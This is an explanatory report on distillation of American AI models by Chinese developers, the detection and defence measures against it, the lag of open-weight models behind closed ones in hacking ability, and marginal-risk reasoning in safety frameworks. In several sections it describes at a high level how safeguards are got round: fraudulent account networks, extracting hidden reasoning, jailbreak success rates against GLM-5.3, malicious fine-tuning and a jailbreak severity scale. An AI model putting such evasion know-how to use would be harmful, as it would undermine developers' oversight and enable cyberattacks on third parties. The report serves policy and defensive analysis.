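Some of the advisory's details are doubtful. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in early 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic released those two models after the middle of that year. The original R1 therefore could not have been trained on their outputs, though later versions of DeepSeek's models could have been.

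In November, a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents found that distillation had spread from academic experiments to ordinary industrial use. For example, Alibaba researchers wrote in 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to create training material for smaller Qwen models. The researchers published this evidence themselves, so it does not depend on the accusers, but the individual projects were far smaller than the alleged campaigns. Chinese government documents encourage distillation in general but do not tell companies to distil American models.

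### How much of Chinese developers' progress it explains

The three US agencies call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. In February, Anthropic made the slightly weaker claim that the companies' progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models.

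Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, along with advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Chan, who testified to a congressional committee on China in April, says distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent. He points to Chinese companies' published innovations, which American researchers recognise as genuine. Toner thinks distillation gives these companies at least some benefit but is unlikely to be the main factor. She adds that public information does not show how large its role is.

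The number of exchanges cannot settle the dispute because it doesn't show how much the companies' models improved. Companies probably wouldn't manage thousands of false accounts to collect useless data, but the size of the benefit remains unclear. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not quantify how much distillation contributed to China's wider AI industry. A direct test would be to train the same model with and without the distilled data, as Kaunismaa and colleagues did on a small scale.

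Some of those making claims also have an interest in the answer. Anthropic supports limits on chip exports to China and argues that the campaigns strengthen the case for them, partly because large-scale distillation requires advanced chips. On the public evidence, distillation did contribute to the companies' models, though it is not known how much, and the models also reflect the companies' own research. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models too.

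How much time a developer could gain by preventing distillation depends on how much distillation has contributed to the recent progress of open-weight models. Blocking it could make these models fall much further behind if it accounted for most of that progress, but the benefit would be smaller if it were one factor among several. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs. Distillation can help a follower catch up faster, but a follower that did nothing else would have to wait for each new teacher model.

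### How developers detect a campaign

A single prompt used for distillation often looks like ordinary work. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst. The prompt becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations of it arrive through hundreds of coordinated accounts.

Investigators can look for shared payment methods, identical timing and technical details that connect accounts. In Moonshot's case, these details matched the public profiles of senior staff. Changes in behaviour can also reveal a campaign. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. According to CyberInsider, the US agencies advise providers to watch for consumer subscriptions with company-sized traffic, new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits, and automated activity around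 the clock.

These methods depend on the developer's position, not on a capability gap. They work best against very large campaigns. Alibaba's campaign peaked at almost 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. Kaunismaa and colleagues used 5,000 answers, about one thirty-thousandth of Alibaba's total. A system that looks for unusual volume could easily miss an attacker who needs so few.

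### The defences and their cost to ordinary users

Banning accounts achieves little if attackers can cheaply replace them. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When it banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to a second group. ASIS International describes a congressional investigation that similarly found Chinese users had kept their access through resellers and foreign intermediaries after American companies tightened their controls.

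Anthropic can now require users to verify their identity if it sees signs of resale or of access from an unsupported country. This makes false accounts more expensive, but an honest customer who travels or uses a shared connection might also have to provide an identity document. Some attackers use credentials stolen from real customers, so a ban can interrupt a legitimate business. Identity checks have no effect on conversations that resellers have already recorded and sold.

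Another defence is to hide the model's full reasoning, which is valuable training data because it contains the steps as well as the answer. Claude now shows users a summary instead. Several developers still found ways to extract the full version, so in Fable 5.1 Anthropic stopped new API accounts from changing the instructions, tools or messages that come before Claude's reasoning in a long conversation.

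Hiding Claude's full reasoning leaves users with less information about how Claude reached an answer, and programmers with less control over long conversations. Anthropic keeps the full reasoning, so its own monitors can still read it, but outside researchers cannot use it to look for misbehaviour. Hiding the reasoning would not have stopped Kaunismaa and colleagues, because they trained their models on ordinary answers.

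Classifiers can block requests that appear to belong to a distillation campaign, and Fable 5 sends such requests to an older model. Its cybersecurity safeguards also made distillation harder. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai tried to collect answers about hacking from Fable, but gave up after the safeguards degraded the results. Its staff then switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, which they considered less well protected.

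According to the US agencies, Moonshot used a significant amount of Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3 despite Fable's safeguards. Fable 5 had been publicly available for less than five weeks in total when Moonshot published K3's weights, so the data probably affected only the last stages of training.

Distillation classifiers can also mistake honest users for distillers. A company that has Claude sort 50,000 customer emails, for example, sends many repetitive requests, as distillers do. Academics often distil commercial models for research, which many people see as legitimate if the academics do not build a competing product. Toner expects many measures against distillation to wrongly flag legitimate work.

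The US agencies recommend a more unusual defence, in which providers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers so that the answers make worse training data. Attackers who are refused know to change their method, but if they do not notice the altered answers, they may waste time and computing power on bad data.

Attackers can weaken this defence by testing the answers. The agencies acknowledge that Chinese companies already run quality checks to detect such countermeasures. A checker much weaker than the guarded model might miss subtle flaws, so the defence partly depends on a capability gap. But an attacker can use a better checker from another company. Z.ai, for example, had Claude Opus 4.6 grade the answers it collected from a different American model.

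A secretly altered answer can be worse for an honest customer than a refusal, because a customer who is refused can complain or use another service, while one who receives slightly faulty code may put it into a product. The agencies' advice therefore applies only when a provider is highly confident that a customer is a distiller. Even then, customers may start to doubt correct answers if they know the provider sometimes alters answers. Anthropic had faced a similar choice over Fable 5's hidden safeguard for AI development, which it soon made visible.

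None of these defences is well suited to stopping an attacker who needs only a few thousand harmless answers. Kaunismaa and colleagues suggest that developers could limit advanced scientific help to people whose identity and purpose they have checked. Anthropic has reached a similar conclusion about biology, because a classifier cannot reliably infer a researcher's intentions from a technical question. These checks would exclude some students and independent scientists who have no institution to vouch for them.

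Before release, developers of open-weight models could also fine-tune their model on a guarded model's answers and test whether their model has become dangerous. They would have to leave a safety margin in case better guarded models to train on appear later, because they cannot recall the weights.

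## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

An attacker who cannot get past a model's safeguards can wait until someone publishes the weights of a comparable model. Recent estimates of this lag range from three to ten months, partly because evaluators test different skills and calculate the lag differently.

### How to compute a lag

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. An open-weight model's lag is the time between its release and the release of the first closed model that scored at least as high.

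Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6. GPT-5 had scored slightly lower in August 2025, with 150.0, and Gemini 3 Pro had scored higher on 18 November 2025, with 153.5. Kimi K2.6 therefore trailed Gemini 3 Pro by 153 days, or about five months.

A small change in score can greatly change the measured lag. If Kimi K2.6 had scored 1.6 points lower, the matching model would have been GPT-5 and the lag would have been more than eight months. Epoch AI's margin of error for the Kimi score runs from 148.4 to 159.3, so the lag of any single model is approximate.

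The calculation also gives the lag on release day, when it is shortest. If nobody had published a better open-weight model by 20 June, the lag would have grown to seven months.

Averages are more reliable. Epoch AI found an average lag of three months in October 2025 and four months for January to May 2026. That change is too small to count as a trend, and Epoch revised its scores between the two estimates. In October it described the gap as about 7 points, similar to the difference between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, but by May its scores for those two models were less than 3 points apart.

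### Why a short lag can hide a large difference in ability

The lag measures time, so what it means for an attacker depends on how fast closed models are improving. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by Lyptus Research that used 291 hacking tasks and measured their difficulty by how long a person would need. Since 2024, the length of task that leading models can complete has doubled about every 5.7 months. Open-weight models trailed by about 5.7 months as well, so they could complete tasks roughly half as long. If progress is steady, the general rule is:

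closed model's task length / open-weight model's task length = 2^(lag / doubling time)

Suppose the best closed model can complete three-hour tasks and open-weight models trail it by 5.7 months. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 9.8 months, the slower rate that Lyptus measured for the whole period since 2019, an open-weight model could complete two-hour tasks. If it doubled every two months, an open-weight model with the same lag could complete only 25-minute tasks.

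Progress can also come in jumps. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and announced Mythos Preview two months later. It had both models try to turn flaws in Firefox into working attacks. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. In another test on 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Mythos Preview was able to run its own code in 21 cases. The only other model to do this succeeded in two cases, with the help of proprietary software.

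When Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June, it was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, so by that measure it lagged by only four months. But Mythos Preview already existed by then. If GLM-5.2 was also about as good as Opus 4.6 at attacking Firefox, the four-month figure understates the gap, because Opus 4.6's attacks almost never worked and Mythos Preview's often did.

### The UK institute's cyber tests

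AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on two kinds of hacking problem. Its narrow tasks each require a specific skill, such as finding a vulnerability or defeating weak encryption. It used 70 of its 96 tasks so that it could compare the results with those of older models:

| Experience a person would typically need | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Technical background, little security experience | 18 |
| 1–3 years in cybersecurity | 25 |
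| 3–10 years | 19 |
| More than 10 years | 8 |

Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At all four levels, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Both open-weight models still matched the same closed models when AISI used all 96 tasks and allowed 50 million tokens.

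For the second kind of problem, AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, with about 20 computers. An attacker must complete 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old model that was not among the best at hacking even when new.

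Together, these results gave a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has few of these networks. It also cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. The networks had no active defenders, so completing one does not mean a model could break into a well-protected company.

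The open-weight models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 on narrow tasks that both models always solved.

For the price of one run with Opus 4.5, an attacker could make about 70 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Repeated runs don't help if the model always stalls at the same step, but a larger budget can help a great deal. In the Lyptus study, GPT-5.3-Codex could complete 3.1-hour tasks with two million tokens and 10.5-hour tasks with ten million. At the measured rate of progress, that improvement would take ten months. An attacker who got a similar benefit from an open-weight model could make up for the whole lag by spending more.

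### Public and private tests

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model's general ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and its hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6. The table gives some of the underlying scores as percentages.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
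|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (attacking Chrome's JavaScript engine) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

PortBench is the only private test in the table, and GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview by much more on it than on SWE-Bench Verified, a public programming test. GPT-5.5's odds of success were five times GLM-5.2's on PortBench but only 1.4 times on SWE-Bench Verified. For Mythos Preview, the ratios were 5.6 and 2.8.

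CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than Opus 4.6 on PortBench, although Z.ai had described the model's coding ability as roughly between that of the newer Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

One possible reason is that problems from public tests can end up in a model's training data. Developers may also concentrate on the skills that well-known tests reward. If followers do this more than leaders, public tests will make the lag look too short. But PortBench may just be a harder test that separates strong models better, and one private test isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

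Easy tests hide differences too. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 scored about the same on GPQA Diamond, where every model in the table got more than 90%. A lag computed from such a test would be close to zero even if the models differed widely on harder problems.

### Comparing the estimates

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* adds two later estimates, one for hacking and one for answering questions about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

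| Evaluator | What it tested | Published | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability | October 2025 | 3 |
| Epoch AI | General ability | May 2026 | 4 |
| CAISI | General ability, GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | about 6 |
| Epoch AI | Furniture photographs | September 2026 | about 7 |
| Lyptus Research | Hacking | 2026 | 5.7 |
| AISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | July 2026 | 4–7 |
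| CAISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | about 4 |
| Epoch AI | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | October 2026 | 6–7 |

Epoch AI's figures suggest that open-weight models are further behind in hacking than in general ability, while CAISI's suggest the opposite. The two groups used different tests and looked at different models, so neither pattern is well established.

Some of the variation in the lag comes from the closed models, whose hacking ability jumped in April 2026 with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. An open-weight model released in June could still show a short lag by matching a closed model from February. By late August, an open-weight model had to match the April models to show a similar lag.

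The measured gap also depends on test conditions. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower on mathematics without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. AISI made no special effort to maximize the open-weight models' performance, and thinks its results slightly underestimate them.

### The case of GLM-5.3

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from general release, according to Chmura's *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (2026). Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and delayed releasing the weights by two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). If GLM-5.3 is as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, the lag from the Mythos Preview announcement to the release of GLM-5.3's weights was a little under five months.

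Z.ai compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos 5, the stronger model that Anthropic released in June. The reporters Baptista and Chen give the results:

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (known vulnerabilities) | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| Attack-development tasks completed in two hours | 105 | 181 |
| Attack-development tasks completed in six hours | 130 | 247 |

GLM-5.3 matched Mythos 5 on known vulnerabilities but was well behind at turning flaws into working attacks. Four more hours raised GLM-5.3's total by 24% and Mythos 5's by 36%.

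A high CyberGym score is weak evidence that a model can find new vulnerabilities. *GLM-5.3* (noze, 2026) notes that when CyberGym's creators used models to look for unknown flaws, the models triggered 759 crashes, which yielded only nine confirmed new vulnerabilities.

GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, close to the 57.2% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview. Different organisations ran these tests, but their methods seem to give similar results, since CAISI measured 38% for Opus 4.8 and Anthropic measured 40%. GLM-5.3 therefore probably came close to Mythos Preview at this skill. It also scored two and a half times as high as GLM-5.2 had two months earlier. Japan's AI Safety Institute likewise found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

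Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic reached a similar conclusion in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, can build complete attacks without human help. They also cited CAISI's September assessment that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

Epoch AI's longer lag of six to seven months would put GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models from about February, which predate Mythos Preview. Both estimates can be right because Epoch AI's index combines several tests, and a model can match Mythos Preview at building attacks while trailing it on other tasks. The shorter lag matters more for an attacker who only needs a working exploit.

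Long attacks remain difficult for GLM-5.3. The security firm Irregular tested it on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, but leading closed models did better.

Even so, GLM-5.3 can already do real damage. Developers often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could use such fixes to work out the original flaws in Firefox and build attacks that needed only one click from the victim. The model did this for six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each.

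GLM-5.3's safeguards did little to prevent misuse. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass them between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards on. Anthropic, which makes Claude, competes with Z.ai, which makes GLM, but CAISI had found similar weaknesses in GLM-5.2. That model refused most openly malicious requests but none of ten exploit-development tasks that didn't state a bad purpose.

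### What makes the lag longer or shorter

Training a model to a given level of ability gets cheaper as methods and chips improve. In 2023, Pilz, Heim and Brown distinguished two effects of this. The access effect is that more developers can afford to reach that level. The performance effect is that every developer gets more ability for the same money, so the richest can move further ahead. Cheaper training therefore gives more developers access to existing abilities but doesn't necessarily help them catch up with the leaders.

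Epoch AI's data illustrate the access effect. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, scored slightly higher than Grok 4, a closed model that xAI had released less than seven months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about 86 times as much computation to train as Kimi K2.5, though its estimate for Grok 4 is speculative. Distillation may explain part of the difference.

A simple model combines both effects. Suppose a leader and a follower use the same methods, but the leader has *k* times as much computing power. Also suppose that the amount of useful training each can do, counting both more chips and better methods, doubles every *T* months. The follower then reaches the leader's current level after

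lag = *T* × log₂(*k*)

If the leader has eight times as much computing power as the follower and useful training doubles every six months, the follower is three doublings behind, a lag of 18 months. If useful training doubles every two months instead, the lag falls to six months. In this model, faster progress shortens the lag even though the leader still has eight times as much computing power.

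The leading open-weight developers are Chinese, and the United States restricts which AI chips they can buy. The formula gives a rough estimate of how much such restrictions can add to the lag. Halving the follower's computing power doubles *k*, which adds *T* months, or six months in the slower case above and two in the faster one. The actual effect could be larger, because developers do not share all their methods and a chip shortage also limits how many experiments a follower can run and how many customers it can serve.

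Pukar Hamal, who runs the security company SecurityPal AI, argued in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) that China lacks the advanced chips and data needed for a competitive frontier model. GLM-5.3, released two months later, still trailed the best closed models, which is consistent with his argument, but it also showed how much a developer could gain without training a new model from scratch.

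According to noze, Z.ai says GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all of its gains came from post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model particular skills. Axios reports that Z.ai had the model practise hacking in controlled environments. A developer with limited chips can therefore concentrate them on one skill and shrink its lag in that skill within weeks, while its general lag stays about the same.

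Developers also affect the lag by deciding which models' weights to publish. Epoch AI lists Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus and Meta's Muse Spark as available only through an API, although both companies have published the weights of other models. If the few developers behind the best open-weight models stopped publishing weights, the lag would grow even with no slowdown in their research. A company could also shorten the lag immediately by publishing the weights of a model it had withheld.

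Closed developers can also use a new model internally before they announce it, in which case a lag counted from the announcement underestimates their lead. The right starting date is less clear for Mythos Preview, because most people could not use it. The public first got a similar model in June, when Anthropic released Fable 5, whose classifiers block much of its hacking ability. GLM-5.3's weights followed less than three months after that release.

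### What the measurements can predict

On current evidence, an ability demonstrated by a closed model will probably appear in an open-weight model within a year. For hacking, most estimates put the lag at four to seven months. In July, AISI warned that its results did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the April jumps. By the end of August, GLM-5.3 had repeated them in at least one important skill.

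Whether the gap is shrinking is much less certain. AISI's estimate fell from 6–10 months to 4–7 in about a year, but Epoch AI's average gap for general ability grew slightly. Extending the line through AISI's midpoints, 8 and 5.5 months, would close the gap in 2028, though that projection rests on only two estimates.

A developer can't use the average lag to predict when a particular dangerous ability will spread. By August, GLM-5.3 had matched Mythos 5 on known vulnerabilities but was still far behind it at building attacks. Hacking results are also weak evidence about biology or other fields, as AISI notes about its own tests. Progress in those fields may depend on physical experiments or on data that trailing developers can't easily get.

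Open-weight models that can run on home computers trail closed models by longer than the leading open-weight models do. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At one byte each, they take up 320 gigabytes, far more than fits on a consumer graphics card. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for such a card take up to a year to match the best closed ones.

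## Judging a safeguard by what attackers already have

When an open-weight model catches up with a guarded one, the guarded model's safeguards prevent less harm, even if they block as many requests as before. Researchers and developers describe this in terms of marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what attackers can already do with other tools.

Suppose 1,000 people a year attempt a certain kind of attack, and 2% succeed with existing tools. If 10% would succeed with a new, unguarded model, its marginal risk is 80 successful attacks. A safeguard that keeps 90% of attackers away from the model sends them back to the existing tools, which prevents 72 attacks:

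attacks prevented = share of attackers blocked × (successes with the unguarded model − successes with other tools)

Another developer then publishes an open-weight model that lets 9% of attackers succeed. The first model's marginal risk falls to 10 attacks, and the same safeguard now prevents only nine. But the total number of successful attacks has risen from 28 to 91, so a model's marginal risk can be low because the world has become more dangerous.

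### The 2024 framework

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this idea into a method for assessing open-weight models. An earlier policy brief by some of the same researchers had already recommended thinking about marginal risk, according to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024). The method has six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
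2. Describe the risk that exists without open-weight models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Present evidence that open-weight models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of the studies incomplete. Those six did not by themselves show an increase in risk, though their warnings could still be right. For example, a model that accurately describes a dangerous pathogen may add little risk if the same description is already online.

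In their own preliminary analyses, the researchers found considerable marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people, because users can fine-tune an open-weight image model to depict a particular person and share the result with people who have no technical skill. They found low marginal risk from automated searches for software vulnerabilities. Attackers already had other automated tools, and the researchers knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open-weight models.

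The second conclusion assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Both assumptions are less safe than they were in 2024, because models such as GLM-5.3 can build complete attacks without human help.

The result also depends on the baseline the evaluator chooses. An evaluator can compare publishing a model's weights with offering the same model through an API, but Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that the API is safe. If users can easily jailbreak the API version, publishing the weights adds less risk than it seems to. Kapoor and colleagues also point out that their method doesn't weigh risks against benefits, so it isn't enough on its own to decide whether to release a model.

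### Scoring a jailbreak by what it adds

Anthropic has applied the same reasoning to jailbreaks. After the suspension of Fable 5, it published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Anthropic scores a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can already do the same | Produces expert-level work, or greatly speeds up experts |
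| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works at the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work to find, or remains confidential | Already public |

The sum of the scores determines a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level should be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or easy to use it is. Evaluators can raise the calculated level but not lower it. For example, they might raise it if the jailbreak has uncovered a new critical flaw in widely used software, or if the developer has no quick way to fix it.

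Capability gain concerns skill in hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns skill in using language models, so a jailbreak that anyone can copy may still give attackers only information they already have. The gain is also smaller if much of the output is wrong, because the attacker then needs expertise to pick out the parts that work.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging tool that let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. The flaw became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and used it to find the flaw when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large and the jailbreak serious. If someone jailbroke a model to do the same today, the level would be zero, because the flaw is well known and every scanner detects it.

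A jailbreak's level can therefore fall without anyone fixing it. Most estimates put open-weight models four to seven months behind leading models in hacking, so a jailbreak that unlocks abilities only leading models have could fall to a much lower level within a year.

The Amazon researchers' jailbreak of Fable 5 would probably score at or near zero, since Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same work. But a developer that chooses the comparison models can influence how jailbreaks of its own product score.

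Another difficulty is that the baseline includes "comparable publicly deployed resources", which could mean other companies' guarded models. Suppose two closed models can find a certain flaw and no unguarded model can. If each counts toward the other's baseline, a jailbreak of either would score zero, even though it gave attackers a new capability. Evaluators can avoid this by checking whether attackers could actually get the other model to do the task, as Kapoor and colleagues recommend for APIs.

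### What Fable 5's classifiers block

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 into four categories: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. Finding a particular vulnerability moves from high-risk to low-risk dual use once other widely available models can easily find it.

Most of the other rules do not mention what rivals' models can do. Anthropic prohibits help with ransomware, data theft and sabotage of power or water systems, and it also aims to block exploit development. It bases the prohibitions on how much more these abilities help attackers than defenders. Some defenders use prohibited techniques, such as evading detection in a test, but Anthropic considers the potential harm too great to allow these techniques.

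### Fine-tuning gpt-oss for maximum harm

OpenAI used marginal risk to help decide whether to publish a model's weights. In August 2025 it released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that before the release, the company asked whether attackers could fine-tune the larger model to "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology.

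"High" is a danger threshold in OpenAI's safety framework. In biology, a model reaches it if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The first question was therefore about the model's absolute capability, and the second was about its marginal risk.

To answer them, OpenAI used malicious fine-tuning, in which a developer trains its own model to be as dangerous as possible. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* assumes an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI first removed the model's refusals, which barely reduced its abilities. It then trained one version on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking puzzles, and did not release either.

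The table compares the fine-tuned biology model with OpenAI's o3 and three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking). OpenAI used a version of o3 without refusals to represent what an attacker might get by jailbreaking o3 or splitting up harmful requests.

| Biology test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
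| Errors in laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished procedures | Worse | Clearly better |
| Average of four tests by SecureBio, a non-profit | Similar | About 3–5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser |

The hacking version improved very little. Its gain on professional-level puzzles was within the margin of error, and it remained behind o3. Neither model could complete any of five simulated network attacks without hints. The original gpt-oss had not refused any of the hacking tests, so removing its refusals could not help. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management.

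OpenAI estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts while searching published code for flaws, but would risk detection if they made them against a live system.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High capability in either field. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored as well as gpt-oss or nearly as well. OpenAI judged that the release might slightly increase biological risk, and says the results contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

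The comparison probably overstated the marginal risk in one respect, because OpenAI did not fine-tune the other open-weight models for harm. It may have understated the model's worst-case ability, since attackers could use more data or better tools than OpenAI. Because gpt-oss passed both tests, the case does not show what OpenAI would do with a model that reached High capability but added little to what its rivals had published.

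### What safety frameworks say about rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in its April 2025 version, considers what happens if a rival develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. Critical is the more dangerous level. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may reduce its own safeguards for that capability, but only under these conditions:

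- The change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer", and shares information to support that claim.

The first condition tests marginal risk. Even when OpenAI does not use this clause, its Safety Advisory Group considers "the baseline risk from other deployments" when deciding whether safeguards are sufficient.

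The last condition may be very easy to meet. If the rival has published its weights, anyone can remove the model's safeguards, so almost any working filter on a closed service is more protective. The clause could also lead to a gradual weakening of safeguards across developers. Suppose three developers rate their safeguards 10, 8 and 3 on the same scale. Under the last condition alone, the first two could each drop to just above 3, because both can compare themselves with the least careful developer. Whether the first condition would prevent this depends on how strictly OpenAI interprets "meaningfully".

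Fortune reported criticism of the clause when OpenAI introduced it. In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classified Astra as the company's first model with Critical cyber capability and still referred readers to the April 2025 update.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) takes a different approach. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing the absolute risk from its models to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. Since February 2026, the policy has separated the protections Anthropic plans to provide regardless of what other companies do from its more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

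The planned protections include minimum standards in some areas. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic says it will keep classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers. It also promises to follow the industry-wide recommendations if it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing so.

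If a rival published a model without safeguards, OpenAI's clause could allow OpenAI to lower an existing standard. Anthropic would keep its own minimum standard but would not have to meet the stricter industry-wide standard alone. Anthropic reasons that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. That is a clearer justification for continuing development than for weakening any particular safeguard.

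### How small steps add up

Critics of marginal risk can object that small increases may add up to a large one. If a rule allows each release to raise the overall risk by 5% compared with the day before, 15 releases that all follow the rule can double it. OpenAI's gpt-oss study advises developers to consider absolute risk too, because a series of open-weight releases could reach High or Critical capability without any single large step.

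Developers can also use each other's releases to justify their own. Suppose two companies plan to publish equally dangerous models in the same week. Each can argue that its own release adds almost no risk, since the other model will be available anyway. Each argument is correct if the other company goes ahead, but the two releases together create a risk that would not exist if both companies had waited. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can identify where developers need to coordinate but cannot make them do it.

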